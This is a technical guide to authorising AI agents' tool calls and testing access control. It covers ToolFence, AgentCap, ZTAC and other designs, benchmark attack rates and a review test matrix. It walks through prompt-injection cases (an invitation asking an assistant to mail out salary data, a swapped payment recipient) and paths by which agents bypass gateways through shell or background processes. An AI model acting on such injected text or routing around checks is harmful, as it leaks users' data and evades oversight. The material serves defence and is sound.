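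Network isolation would also block the direct connection and protect the inference port. It would not stop Ana's assistant from requesting Ben's leave record, because that request goes from the application to the gateway and on to the tool server, and the network permits each of these connections. A firewall cannot distinguish Ben's record from Ana's. Only a component that can identify both the requester and the record's owner can refuse the request, which here means the tool server or the database.

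### Actions that never reach the check

An agent that can run commands has many more ways to act than calling a remote tool. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, including shell commands, direct network connections and scheduled jobs. They then worked out which paths each placement covers:

- A gateway in front of web-based tool servers checks one path.
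- A gateway that also handles local tool servers checks three.
- The agent runtime's own permission system checks five.
- A monitor in the operating system's kernel could check 13, but it sees file names and network addresses, not the tool or the user's session.

Five paths bypass an authorisation check placed anywhere but the kernel, so adding a gateway check to a runtime check does not cover them. One is a background process that keeps running after the call that started it ends.

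These counts come from analysis. The experiments covered only four of the paths and used 15 fixed actions, with no model choosing them. A runtime check and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. All three controls together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues ran ActPlane separately from the other two. An action counts as checked if it reached an enforcement point, even if the decision there was wrong.

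*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) found the same weakness with a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. In tests with two agent runtimes, the built-in shell, file and web tools were still enabled, and the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without calling the gateway. An operator has to disable the overlapping tools and block other outbound connections. The gateway should also hold the credentials, so that an agent that bypasses it cannot sign in.

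Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, measured how many more attacks succeed when an agent can bypass the authorisation check. Commey's system, ZTAC, confines a programming agent in a sandbox whose only exit leads to a broker, a separate program that checks each request. Two of 74 scripted attacks succeeded against this system. Without the sandbox, but with the same broker and rules, 12 succeeded, ten of them without going through the broker.

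The company's assistant has no command line and can call only remote tools, so most of the 15 paths do not exist for it. Removing a capability the assistant doesn't need is easier than monitoring how it uses that capability.

### One denied call under different placements

Surapani and colleagues trace one example through several placements of the check. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address.

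1. The system gives the task permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The assistant lists the meetings, which the permission covers. The system labels the text of the invitations as untrusted.
3. The model proposes a call to read the salary record. The system refuses, because the task does not include personnel data and the idea for the call came from untrusted text.
4. The model proposes an email to the outside address. The system refuses again, because the task does not include sending anything.
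5. The system records the decision, and the user can review it.

If only one component makes the check, the result depends on which one. A guard next to the model receives the proposed email and can block it, but has no record that the address came from an invitation unless the runtime supplies that history. The guard is also bypassed if a second agent calls the email tool by another path. A wrapper around the email tool can check the recipient and refuse all outside addresses, but it cannot distinguish this email from one the user asked for. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient. Without information about the task, it must either block every outside email or let this one through.

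Only the runtime has enough information to make the decision as described, but only the email service can refuse a call that bypassed the runtime. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers. The trace is a worked example, not an experiment. Two recent designs address this separation of information and control differently. ToolFence makes a more detailed check in the runtime, and AgentCap sends a signed result of the check with the call.

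### ToolFence and the payment's recipient

Many attacks use a tool that the task needs. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and an attacker injects an instruction to pay the same amount to another account. The tool and the amount are correct, so a list of permitted tools would let the payment through.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also limits the arguments. Before the task starts, a separate model reads the user's request and a trusted list of tools, but no outside content. It drafts a set of permissions, each naming a tool, the allowed sources for its sensitive arguments and how many times it may be used. Ordinary code then checks every call against these permissions. In the example, the recipient must come from the bill and the agent may pay only once, so the code refuses both the substituted account and a second payment.

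On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, ToolFence cut the attacks' success rate from 21.2% to zero with the model Qwen3-max. It raised the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, an earlier defence that also reached zero, took 81.7 seconds.

The argument checks account for much of the protection. On another benchmark, with Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% without those checks. In a separate test with 285 unauthorised calls, checking only the tool let 254 through. Adding checks on sources, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to five. The researchers designed many of those calls to break the stage and usage limits, so the size of the improvement depends partly on their choice of calls.

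All five remaining errors came from one task in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number, described as the new landlord's. A check on where a value came from cannot catch this, because the value came from the user.

ToolFence lets a second model grant a permission during the task if a call needs one that the first draft left out. Removing this feature reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, but attackers can try to deceive the second model. In the AgentLAB benchmark, attackers spread instructions over several records so that the harmful step looks necessary. These attacks still succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max. Li and colleagues report that the second model may grant overly broad permissions in such cases.

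### AgentCap's short-lived permissions

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) splits the check into two steps. A policy engine first examines each proposed call. If the call passes, the engine signs a short-lived permission that names the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the declared purpose. A gateway then verifies the signature and forwards the call to the tool server. In its example policy for a bank, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and can be used only once. The agent must already hold permission to read the balance, and the engine refuses a recipient whose name appears only in untrusted text.

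The gateway receives a signed decision, so it doesn't need the whole history of the task. Each step took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

| Design | Benchmark | Model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | 2.0 points |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB | Qwen3-max | 76.3% | 29.4% | 1.3 points |
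| AgentCap | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| AgentCap | InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| AgentCap | InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

The rows for the two designs are not comparable because the models and the attacks differ. AgentCap's figures also come from single runs with policies that the researchers wrote by hand for each benchmark.

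AgentCap's policies had gaps that the two zeros for GPT-5.4 do not reflect. Some attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o used arguments that the policy did not protect or text that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The policy was apparently the same for both models, so the gaps remained, but GPT-5.4 did not make a harmful call that they would have allowed. Other successful attacks changed only the model's written answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

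Two details limit what the signed permission proves. The declared purpose of a call stops an agent from reusing a permission for something else, but it is not evidence of good intent because the model declares it. The permission's listed fields also omit arguments such as the recipient. The engine checks the recipient when it issues the permission, but the gateway later compares only the action and the resource, so the design relies on trusted code to use the recipient the engine approved.

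### Checking a name and using an object

A server can check access to one object and then return another. Suppose the company's document store lets employees create shortcuts, and Ana's assistant asks for a document called "latest-letter". The server finds that name in Ana's folder and allows the request. But the name is a shortcut to Ben's salary letter, which the server returns. The server correctly checked that Ana could use the shortcut, but didn't check whether she could read the letter.

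Commey finds that many of the flaws researchers disclosed in programming agents in 2025 and 2026 arose because a check approved a file name, command or folder that a later step interpreted differently. Operating-system designers have known about this problem for decades. Agents make it more serious because an attacker can steer them into creating the misleading names.

The remedy is to put the steps in the right order:

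1. Resolve the name to the object that the operation would actually use, and note its permanent identifier.
2. Decide whether the caller may perform this action on that object.
3. Use the object by its identifier, and stop if it has changed since the decision.

A database can combine the last two steps if the query includes the permission check. If the query selects record 4417 only where Ana is the owner, nothing can change between the check and the read.

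A person's approval also needs to be checked just before the action. If Ben approves "send the report", somebody could replace the report before the assistant sends it. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes an approval that covers one exact action and can be used only once. Just before the action, a final check confirms that details such as the recipient and the content still match what was approved. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, uses the phrase "checked once, trusted forever" for the more general mistake of relying on an earlier check without repeating it.

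Commey tested ZTAC, which resolves names first, and simpler defences against the same 74 attacks. Against a list of allowed tools, 66 attacks succeeded, and adding a sandbox for commands reduced that to 56. ZTAC let two through and held 14 for a person to review. The two attacks that succeeded against ZTAC hid a secret in traffic to an address that the policy allowed.

The protection interferes with some ordinary work. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only four of seven longer workflows. Commey also wrote both the attacks and the defence, so an outside attacker might do better. During development, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC, and seven were gaps between a name and the object it referred to, which is the mistake ZTAC was meant to prevent.

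### One central policy or a check in every service

A central policy lets auditors read the rules in one place and lets the company change a rule for everybody at once. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal runs its language-model traffic this way, through a gateway that serves more than 12,000 developers and handles about 200 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In a benchmark with a simulated model, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to each request.

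The drawback of a shared policy service is that one fault affects every service that uses it, and an outage stops them all. PayPal reports 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A policy service with 99.9% availability would be down for almost nine hours a year, and every assistant that relied on it would have to stop for as long.

Checks in every service avoid this and also cover direct connections, since every request to the leave server must pass that server's own check. The leave server can also look up who owns each record. But separate checks become inconsistent over time. If 40 services each keep their own copy of a rule, and each has an independent 1% chance of missing a change to it, there is about a 33% chance that at least one still applies the old rule.

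A company can write its authorisation policy in one place and enforce it in another. Mellafe Zuvic points out that the same decision code can run inside the application, in a small proxy beside it or in a central gateway. The protection is the same in all three, provided that every call with an effect passes through the code. The company can therefore write its general rules once, test them, and send numbered versions to each service.

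Rules about individual records belong with the service that holds them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) states that its gateway supplements the authorisation in the systems behind it rather than replacing it. At Ana's employer, the central policy could define which roles may use which tools and forbid sending personnel data outside the company, while the leave server determines whose record Ana may read.

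The two layers do not need to agree on everything, because under the intersection rule each check can only narrow what a call may do. An extra check can still block a legitimate request, and staff then need to find out which layer blocked it and why.

Zhou and Zhang give another reason to keep several checks. Permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to somebody else. The document store can check the first permission, but the email service has to check the second.

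### When the policy service is unavailable

If a server cannot get an answer from the policy service, it should refuse the request. LiteLLM's fallback shows what can happen when code continues after a failed check. But "unavailable" covers several different faults, and PayPal's gateway treats them differently:

- If the service that makes access decisions is down, or a rule produces an error, the gateway refuses the request.
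- If a new version of the policy fails to load, the gateway keeps using the last valid version.
- If the policy or the list of models is invalid when the gateway starts, the gateway does not start.
- If the service that collects usage statistics is down, requests continue as normal.

Keeping the last valid version is sensible for rules that change slowly but riskier for facts about people, which can change within a day. Stored lists and decisions therefore need a maximum age, after which the server refuses the request. The limit depends on the action. A ten-minute-old decision may be acceptable for reading the holiday calendar but not for changing a salary.

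The server should also report that the check could not run, rather than that Ana lacks permission. Otherwise she may request access she already has, or the assistant may try another tool to get the same result.

New rules can cause outages too. PayPal first runs new spending limits in "shadow mode", in which the gateway records which requests a limit would have blocked but lets them through. This is a good way to find mistakes, but a rule in shadow mode doesn't block anything, so an existing access check should stay active while its replacement is being tested.

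### Which identities and decisions to log

A log that records only "the assistant read record 4417" does not show whether anybody had the right to ask for it. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test on existing records of agents' work. Those records rarely included approvals and never included times.

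Based on the fields that these two papers recommend, the log entry for Ana's shortcut could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | Ana, from the verified token |
| Programs acting for her | The assistant, then the document server |
| Task and approval | Summarise my letters; no separate approval |
| Action | Read |
| Name requested | latest-letter |
| Object found | Ben's salary letter, version 3 |
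| Decision | Refused, because Ana is not a permitted reader |
| Rule | Rule 14 in policy version 52 |
| Time and result | 10:02:17; no content returned |

The server should log allowed calls as well as refused ones, because misuse of a program with wide permissions may never cause a refusal. A series of refusals can reveal an agent that is trying one record after another.

The server should log the authorisation decision before it acts and the result afterwards. ZTAC does this and does not carry out an operation if it cannot write the first entry. *Bounded Agents* likewise refuses an action when its evidence store is unreachable. PayPal, by contrast, lets requests continue when its statistics service fails. A company can reasonably accept gaps in traffic statistics, but not in the only record of who read a salary letter.

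Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the log where the agent cannot write to it. They also link the entries with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before:

*hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, entry n)*

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes its hash, so the next entry no longer matches. The chain alone does not reveal if someone has removed the last few entries, because a shorter chain is still valid. Someone with full control of an unsigned log could also recalculate every hash. The operator therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

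Logs can leak data too, so they should never contain passwords or working tokens, and most entries do not need document text. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes and keeping any full text in a separate store with restricted access. If someone has a legal right to have personal data erased, Kodathala's system deletes the encrypted content but keeps the log entry, so the chain stays intact.

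## How security reviewers find every route and test it

Ana's employer can protect only the routes it knows about, so an authorised security review starts by listing every route. The reviewers then write down how each route should respond to each kind of caller, send requests as each kind of caller, and compare the responses with what they wrote.

### Building the inventory

No single source lists every route, because each one covers a different part of the system.

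| Source | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Routes that developers defined, including undocumented ones | Routes that libraries add, and old versions still running elsewhere |
| API descriptions | Documented routes and their arguments | Anything the developers left out |
| Gateway and cloud configuration | Public addresses, forwarding rules and firewall openings | Direct connections inside the network |
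| Network listeners on each machine | Open ports, including the inference server's | The individual routes behind a port |
| Tool lists | Each tool server's tools and their arguments | Tools that the server hides from the account making the request |
| Domain names, certificates and deployment records | Test copies and retired versions | Machines that somebody set up by hand |

A tool server may return a shorter list of tools to callers with fewer permissions, so reviewers should request the list with an administrator's account. A local tool server that uses standard input and output has no port, so a network scan cannot find it, and reviewers have to look for it on the machines themselves. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* describes a tool that searches for unregistered agents in a similar way, by checking running processes, configuration files and code repositories.

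The reviewers then compare the lists, and the mismatches are often the most useful result. At Ana's employer, the current source code doesn't contain the older chat API, but the gateway still forwards requests to it. The design allows only the gateway to reach the inference server, but a scan from an ordinary office computer finds the server's port open. For each mismatch, somebody has to decide whether to document the route, restrict it or switch it off. If no team claims a route, it is usually best to switch it off after checking the logs for anyone who still depends on it.

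Stacklok's *The MCP Security Checklist*, from a company that sells software for running tool servers, recommends keeping the reconciled list as a permanent register of each approved tool server's version, source repository and deployment status. It also recommends an automated search that reports any server running without approval.

Reviewers can also find a missing check by reading the source code, without sending a request. In Aix-DB, all but one of the routes verified the caller's token. A reviewer who listed every route beside its check would have seen one blank entry, while someone without the code would have had to find the route and try it.

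The inventory should list operations as well as addresses. Reading a conversation and deleting it often use the same address with different request methods, and a developer may have protected only one of the two operations.

### Writing the expected results first

Suppose a tester finds that Dan, who works in sales, can open one of Ana's conversations. Without a written rule, the tester has to guess whether Dan should have access. OWASP's *V8*, the authorisation chapter in version 5.0 of its general standard for web applications, calls for documented rules that are clear enough for developers, administrators and testers to act on. The rules should include the circumstances that affect a decision, such as the caller's device or location.

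The expected results should come from the people responsible for the data. If a tester works them out from the code, any mistake in the code becomes part of the expected result and the test passes.

Each test combines an identity, a route and an object. To test one check at a time, the caller's credential should be correct in every respect except the one under test. The matrix for the company's assistant uses six callers:

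- **No credential:** a program that sends the request without signing in.
- **Expired credential:** Ana's own token, an hour after it expired. Servers often allow a few minutes' difference between clocks, so a token that has only just expired would be a poor test.
- **Another user:** Dan, who has an ordinary account and no special role.
- **Another tenant:** Carla, who works at a subsidiary that shares the assistant but must not share its data. Carla is an administrator there, so her role may get her past a function-level check, and only a check on the tenant will stop her.
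- **Wrong server:** Ana's valid token for the travel server.
- **Administrator:** Mia, who may edit every department's system prompt but has no personnel duties.

| Request | No credential | Expired | Dan | Carla | Wrong server | Mia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ana's conversation through the current chat API | 401 | 401 | 404 | 404 | 401 | 404 |
| Do the same through the older chat API | No service | No service | No service | No service | No service | No service |
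| Run a prompt on the inference port | No connection | No connection | No connection | No connection | No connection | No connection |
| Edit the prompt for Ana's department | 401 | 401 | 403 | 404 | 401 | Allowed |
| Read Ana's leave record through the tool server | 401 | 401 | Refused | Refused | 401 | Refused |
| Search the document index for Ana's salary letter | 401 | 401 | Results without the letter | Results without the letter | 401 | Results without the letter |

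Dan's results cover both levels of authorisation. A function-level rule stops him from editing any prompt, and an object-level rule stops him from reading Ana's conversations, though he may read others. OWASP's older web standard also calls for authorisation decisions at both the route and the resource behind it. Mia's column tests whether an administrator of one function has also gained administrator rights over everything else. Classmethod's *OWASP API Security TOP 10* (2020) quotes OWASP's explanation that function-level flaws tend to arise from complicated hierarchies of groups and roles, and from an unclear separation between administrative and ordinary functions. The prompt-editing row is therefore worth testing with more roles than the six callers here have.

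The matrix also needs requests that should succeed. Otherwise, a broken tool server that refuses everybody would pass every test in its row. For example, Ana must be able to read her own leave record with the same request that fails for Dan.

The inference row needs a second round of tests. When every connection from the office fails, the reviewers know that the firewall works, but not whether the server itself checks the key. They should repeat the requests on every route from the gateway's machine, without the key, because vLLM checks its key on only some routes.

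Past flaws suggest other callers to add to the test matrix. One is a caller with a made-up token, because LiteLLM's gateway rejected such a token and then let the request through anyway. Another is an account still waiting for approval, which would have exposed a flaw in old versions of Open WebUI.

### What 401, 403 and 404 should mean

A 401 means the server has not established who is calling. Stacklok's checklist tests for a 401 with three connection attempts, one without a token, one with an expired token and one with a token issued for a different audience. None should give access to tools.

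A 403 means the server has identified the caller but refused the action. Stacklok's test for this is to sign in with a read-only role and call a tool that writes or deletes.

A 404 normally means that nothing exists at that address. The HTTP standard also lets a server return a 404 instead of a 403 to hide that something exists from a caller who isn't allowed to see it, so Dan gets a 404 for Ana's conversation. A 403 would confirm that the conversation exists, and by trying one number after another he could work out how many conversations the company has stored.

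A 404 is harder to interpret than a 403 because a tester who mistypes the address also gets one. Ana's successful request to the same address rules out a typo. The tester should also compare Dan's 404 for Ana's conversation with his 404 for a conversation number that has never existed. If the two responses differ in wording or length, or if one takes noticeably longer to arrive, Dan can still tell which conversations are real.

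A 403 where the matrix has a 404 is a small leak. A 401 where it has a 403 is mostly an inconvenience, since the client may keep asking the user to sign in again. Both are less serious than a 200 that wrongly returns the record, so a report should not count all mismatches equally.

### Checking the logs and the data

A status code alone doesn't show whether the server protected the data. Some applications send the sign-in page with a success code, which a simple script would record as open access. An MCP tool can report an error inside an otherwise successful response, so a 200 from the tool server may contain a refusal. A search by Dan should succeed, but the results should not include Ana's letter.

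A refusal can also be misleading, because the action may have happened anyway. Stacklok warns about tools that carry out an action and only then return an error from the system behind them. So after the server refuses Dan's edit, the tester has to read the stored prompt to confirm that it has not changed.

A refusal written by the model is the weakest evidence of all. Suppose Dan asks the assistant for Ana's leave balance, and it replies that it cannot share other people's records. There are at least three possible explanations:

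- The model declined without making a tool call, so the test never reached the tool server.
- The model made the call and the tool server refused it, which is the result the reviewers want.
- The tool server returned Ana's record and the model chose not to repeat it. The check is missing, and Dan may be able to get the record by rewording his question.

Dan sees the same polite sentence each time. To tell which explanation is correct, the tester needs the tool server's log and the result the server sent back.

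The tester puts a different random phrase in each test record as a marker, then searches for these phrases in every response, tool result, cache and log. If the phrase from Ana's record turns up anywhere in Dan's session, some component has disclosed it, whatever the assistant said.

Reviewers should also test the log entries. Stacklok expects one for every tool call, with the caller's identity, the tool, the arguments, the result, the time and an identifier that links the call to the original request. If the entry for Dan's request names only the service account, the tool server may be unable to tell Dan from Ana. For search, NHIMG's *How do organisations know if GenAI authorization is actually working?* recommends records that identify which document or field the filter removed. Without such a record, reviewers may not know whether the filter removed a missing letter or the search engine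 ranked it too low.

### Testing each tool directly and through the model

A model that usually behaves well can hide a missing check. Suppose a tester asks the assistant for Ana's record 50 times from Dan's account, and the model never makes the call. If the true chance of a call is *p* per attempt, the chance of seeing none in 50 is

*(1 − p)^50*

A model that makes the forbidden call about once in 17 attempts still has a 5% chance of refusing fifty times in a row, so fifty refusals don't rule out such a model. They also provide no evidence about the tool server. One request for the forbidden call, sent straight to the tool server with Dan's token, shows whether the server rejects it.

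Direct tests can also use arguments that a model would rarely output, such as a record number from another tenant or a header that doesn't match the body. Open Security Architecture, a library of security design patterns, calls for security testing of every custom tool, including its authorisation checks and error handling. It says the tool should verify each request independently and not rely on the permissions that the agent claims to have. CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol* lists what a server or gateway must enforce, from token validation to access lists on tools, and reviewers can use that list as a set of direct tests.

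But direct tests can pass while the assistant is insecure. If the tester sends Dan's token to the tool server, the server refuses Ana's record. In production, the agent runtime might send a service account's token instead, and the server would allow the same request. Only a test that runs from Dan's chat window to the database log can show whose identity the request carried. The search filter, the conversation history and any caches also need testing along this full path.

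For these end-to-end tests, the reviewers can replace the model with a small program that always outputs the forbidden call. Every run then tests the rest of the system against the worst case, and the result no longer depends on how the model's output varies between runs or on later model updates.

Some flaws appear only when a user's access changes during a session. In one of Stacklok's tests, the tester signs in, revokes the token and then calls a tool, which should return a 401. Many tool servers will fail this test even though they verify every token. A signed token contains its own expiry time, and a server that checks only the token will accept it until then, even if someone has revoked it. The operator can have the server check each token with the authorisation server, or issue tokens that last only a few minutes, as Stacklok recommends, and accept a short delay before revocation takes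 effect. A related test removes Dan from a group while he is signed in, to show how long the servers keep using stored permissions.

### Why testing a sample is weak

Reviewers with little time often test a sample of routes. If a system has *N* routes of which *k* are open, and they test *n* chosen at random, the chance of missing every open route is

*C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)*

where *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a single open route, this simplifies to 1 − *n/N*. A review that tests 20 of 200 routes therefore misses one open route 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the reviewers would have to test 190.

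Sampling is more likely to detect a problem that affects many routes. If 22 of the 200 routes are open, roughly the proportion that CodeWall reported for Lilli, a sample of 20 has about a 9% chance of missing all of them. Testing 25 routes lowers that chance to below 5%. But 20 tests would find only 2.2 of the 22 open routes on average, so a company that fixed only the reported routes would leave about 20 open.

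Testing a sample of routes can show that a development team tends to leave out checks, but it can't show that every route has them. Choosing the riskiest routes improves the odds of finding a missing check if the reviewers guess well, but a forgotten route is often one that nobody considered risky.

A script can test every combination of route, caller and object quickly. For example, 200 routes with six callers and two objects each require 2,400 requests, which take 40 minutes at one request a second. Most of the effort goes into deciding the expected results, which the company has to do anyway to write the checks.

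### Tests that fail when a route has no policy

A review describes the system on the day of the test, but developers may add routes later. G5 Cybersecurity's copy of version 4 of the OWASP web standard advises turning access control tests into automated unit and integration tests, and OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* gives similar advice for authorisation logic. Unit tests call the function that makes the access decision on its own, while integration tests send real requests to a running copy of the application.

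The matrix can become such a test with little change. The company keeps a policy file with one entry for every route, stating who may call it and which objects they may use. Each time developers propose a change to the code, the build system does the following:

1. It starts the application with test accounts and test records, and asks the web framework for its complete list of routes.
2. It compares that list with the policy file. If a route has no entry, the build fails and the change cannot go live.
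3. It sends the matrix's requests and compares the status codes and returned data with the expected results.
4. After each refused edit or deletion, it reads the stored data to confirm that nothing changed.

The second step applies default deny during development. Every route, even a login page, needs an entry declaring who may use it, so someone must make that decision before release. This rule would have blocked the release of Aix-DB's unprotected route if the developers had been unable to say who could legitimately call it without authenticating.

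A developer in a hurry can still get past it by copying "any signed-in employee" from the entry above, so someone else should approve changes to the policy file. A one-line change that opens a route to all employees is much easier to notice there than in several hundred lines of code.

Reviewers also need to check that the tests can detect a missing ownership check. They can do this by removing the check from a private copy of the application and running the build. If the build still succeeds, the test isn't checking ownership, perhaps because the test users, Dan and Ana, accidentally share an account.

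A build covers only its own program, so it cannot find the inference port, a gateway rule edited by hand, or an older version on another machine. The company also needs a scheduled job that repeats the network scan, collects the tool lists and gateway settings, and reports differences from the inventory. Stacklok recommends reviewing permissions every quarter and within 48 hours of adding a tool. An automated comparison can do the first part of that review every night.

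### The OWASP AI Security Verification Standard

Reviewers can start from the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a catalogue of testable requirements for systems that use AI, which OWASP modelled on its web standard. Version 1.0 has 12 chapters containing 191 requirements, each assigned to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. Ana's assistant is an internal tool, but it handles leave records and salary letters, which are personal data, so it belongs at Level 2.

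Three chapters are directly relevant to the matrix. Chapter 5 covers access control and identity for both users and AI components. Chapter 9 covers agents, and its requirements include human approval for high-impact actions, agent identity and authorisation at run time, according to *OWASP AISVS 1.0* by Beard, a consultant at the assurance company LRQA. Chapter 10 covers MCP, and Beard says it includes validating the access token on every request, authorising individual tools and permitting only approved servers. The "wrong server" column of the matrix tests token validation, and Dan's column tests the authorisation of individual tools.

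Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 in the released agent chapter reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A written schedule alone would show only that somebody intended to rotate them, so a reviewer could ask for the schedule, compare it with the dates on which the company issued the assistant's credentials, and then try the previous credential, which the server should reject with a 401.

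The version number in that label matters because the requirements and their numbering changed before release. In *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a pre-release draft of the same chapter, 9.4.3 concerned tamper-evident logs. The draft's rule on rotating credentials had a different number, and it also required rotation after signs of compromise, with rapid revocation. The standard shrank too. In late June, a conference programme from OWASP (2026) still described more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters. A company that built its checklist from a draft should compare it with the release before claiming to meet version 1.0.

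The drafts are still a useful source of tests because they often go into more detail. The draft agent chapter requires every access decision to be made by code or a policy engine, "never by the AI model itself". It also requires the system to check the agent's permissions and the user's delegated permissions separately and refuse if either is insufficient. This is the intersection rule without the task. Both were Level 2 requirements in the draft, so a company aiming only for Level 1 could have skipped them. *付録 D*, a draft appendix in a Japanese edition, lists controls from the access control chapter, including a second factor for high-risk operations, database rules for individual rows and narrowly scoped tokens for agents. One common pitfall it lists is failing to reconsider authorisation when circumstances change during a session.

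A short requirement in a standard can take a lot of work to verify. "Authorise every tool call" is one line on a checklist, but a system meets it only if it authorises calls to every tool by every route. A reviewer who ticks the box after trying three tools may have missed a tool or route that lacks the check.

Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) argues for using the standard before there is anything to test. In the consultancy's experience, sending development teams AISVS questionnaires during design leads to fewer redesigns and less repair work later. Blueinfy gives no figures and sells such assessments, but the argument is plausible for authorisation. If the personnel database has no way to receive Ana's identity, asking about it during design takes far less work than rebuilding the connection after launch.

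### How AISVS fits with OWASP's other guidance

AISVS supplements OWASP's web and API guidance. The general web standard covers the prompt-editing route and the older chat API, which are ordinary web routes. OWASP's list of API risks separates missing object-level checks from missing function-level checks, which helps reviewers classify what they find. OWASP (2025) ranks broken access control first among its ten main risks for web applications, so these ordinary routes are worth reviewers' time.

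The lists of top risks are meant to raise awareness, and a system cannot pass or fail them. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) published a new list for language-model applications in September, along with an Agent Control Standard for securing agents. OWASP's AI Testing Guide is closer to a test method, but it covers the trustworthiness of AI systems in general, which is much broader than access control. For the six-route assistant, the web standard and the three AISVS chapters would supply most of the requirements, and the matrix would supply the tests.

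### Scanners, human reviewers and AI agents

Automated scanners are good at repeating a simple test on many addresses. They can find open ports, software versions with known vulnerabilities, and routes that respond without a login. They are poor at object-level checks because they have no information about which user should own which object. If Dan can open Ana's conversation, a scanner can miss the flaw because the response is a normal page sent to a signed-in user.

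The evidence suggests that scanners find only some flaws. The OWASP web standard, in a version several years old that G5 Cybersecurity reproduces, says that scanners cannot complete more than half of its requirements without human help, and that access control testing needs people. Karl and colleagues tried two commercial scanners, and both overlooked the missing login in most programs. CodeWall says that a standard scanner missed the injection flaw in Lilli.

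Specialised tools do better at the tasks they were built for. In the May 2026 study of MCP servers, most of the purpose-built detector's alerts were correct, but a person still had to confirm them and look at the consent pages.

Human reviewers can consider what a route is for. Müller's finding in Open WebUI depended on knowing that a tool's settings might contain an administrator's API key. A program without that information would have classified the response as harmless configuration. People can also notice that a rule is wrong even when the code follows it correctly. Their main weakness is coverage. Few people can compare 2,400 responses by hand without losing concentration, so reviews end up covering only a sample.

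AI agents have some of the strengths of both. CodeWall's agent started from Lilli's public documentation and eventually combined two different flaws, which a fixed list of tests would be unlikely to do. Given the low cost that Price reported, this is strong evidence that an agent can find serious flaws cheaply. CodeWall doesn't report what the agent missed or how a human team would have done on the same system, so the result isn't evidence of complete coverage.

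An agent has the same difficulty as a scanner when nobody has written down the access rules. It can guess from the word "private" that Dan should not read a file, but it cannot know whether Mia's job includes reading conversations. If it drafts the expected test results from the source code, it may copy the developers' mistakes, so the personnel department still has to approve the draft.

| Method | Best use in the review | Likely to miss |
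|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Searching all addresses for open ports and missing logins every night | Access to the wrong person's data, and flaws that need several steps |
| Matrix tests | Repeating every known rule after each change | Callers, objects and routes that nobody put in the matrix |
| Human reviewer | Deciding the expected results and examining new features | Rare omissions among hundreds of similar routes |
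| AI agent | Exploring unfamiliar routes and combining small flaws | Rules that exist only in people's heads |

The matrix tests would have caught Lilli's unauthenticated routes and Open WebUI's exposed files, but not LiteLLM's injection flaw, because none of the six callers sends a credential that contains database commands. A company therefore needs some testing that goes beyond its own list. It can then add an agent's discoveries to the matrix as new rows or columns, so that later tests check for them.

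### Permission and test data

The reviewers need written permission from the owner of every system they will test. The permission should list the addresses, accounts, dates and permitted methods, and give a telephone number for someone who can stop the test. Permission from Ana's employer does not cover a calendar service that another company runs, even though the assistant holds a key for it. A public disclosure policy may not be sufficient permission, as the dispute over CodeWall's test of Lilli shows.

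Test accounts and invented records avoid most of the privacy problems. The reviewers create four fictional employees, Ana, Dan, Carla and Mia, and give each one a conversation, a leave record and a letter with its own marker phrase. If Dan can read Ana's letter, the reviewers have proved the flaw without opening a real employee's letter. When a test unexpectedly returns real data, the tester should stop, save only the minimum that demonstrates the flaw, and tell the owner.

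Reviewers should test requests that change or delete data on a separate copy of the system. When Wiz edited a live post on Moltbook to prove it had write access, agents could have read the altered text. The copy needs the same settings as production, since a different firewall rule or default key can make the results worthless. Reviewers can then confirm the important settings in production with read-only requests.

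The reviewers' notes also need protection, because a finished matrix lists every route and shows which ones an attacker could exploit until they are repaired. The notes should not contain working tokens, and the company should cancel the test accounts' credentials when the review ends.

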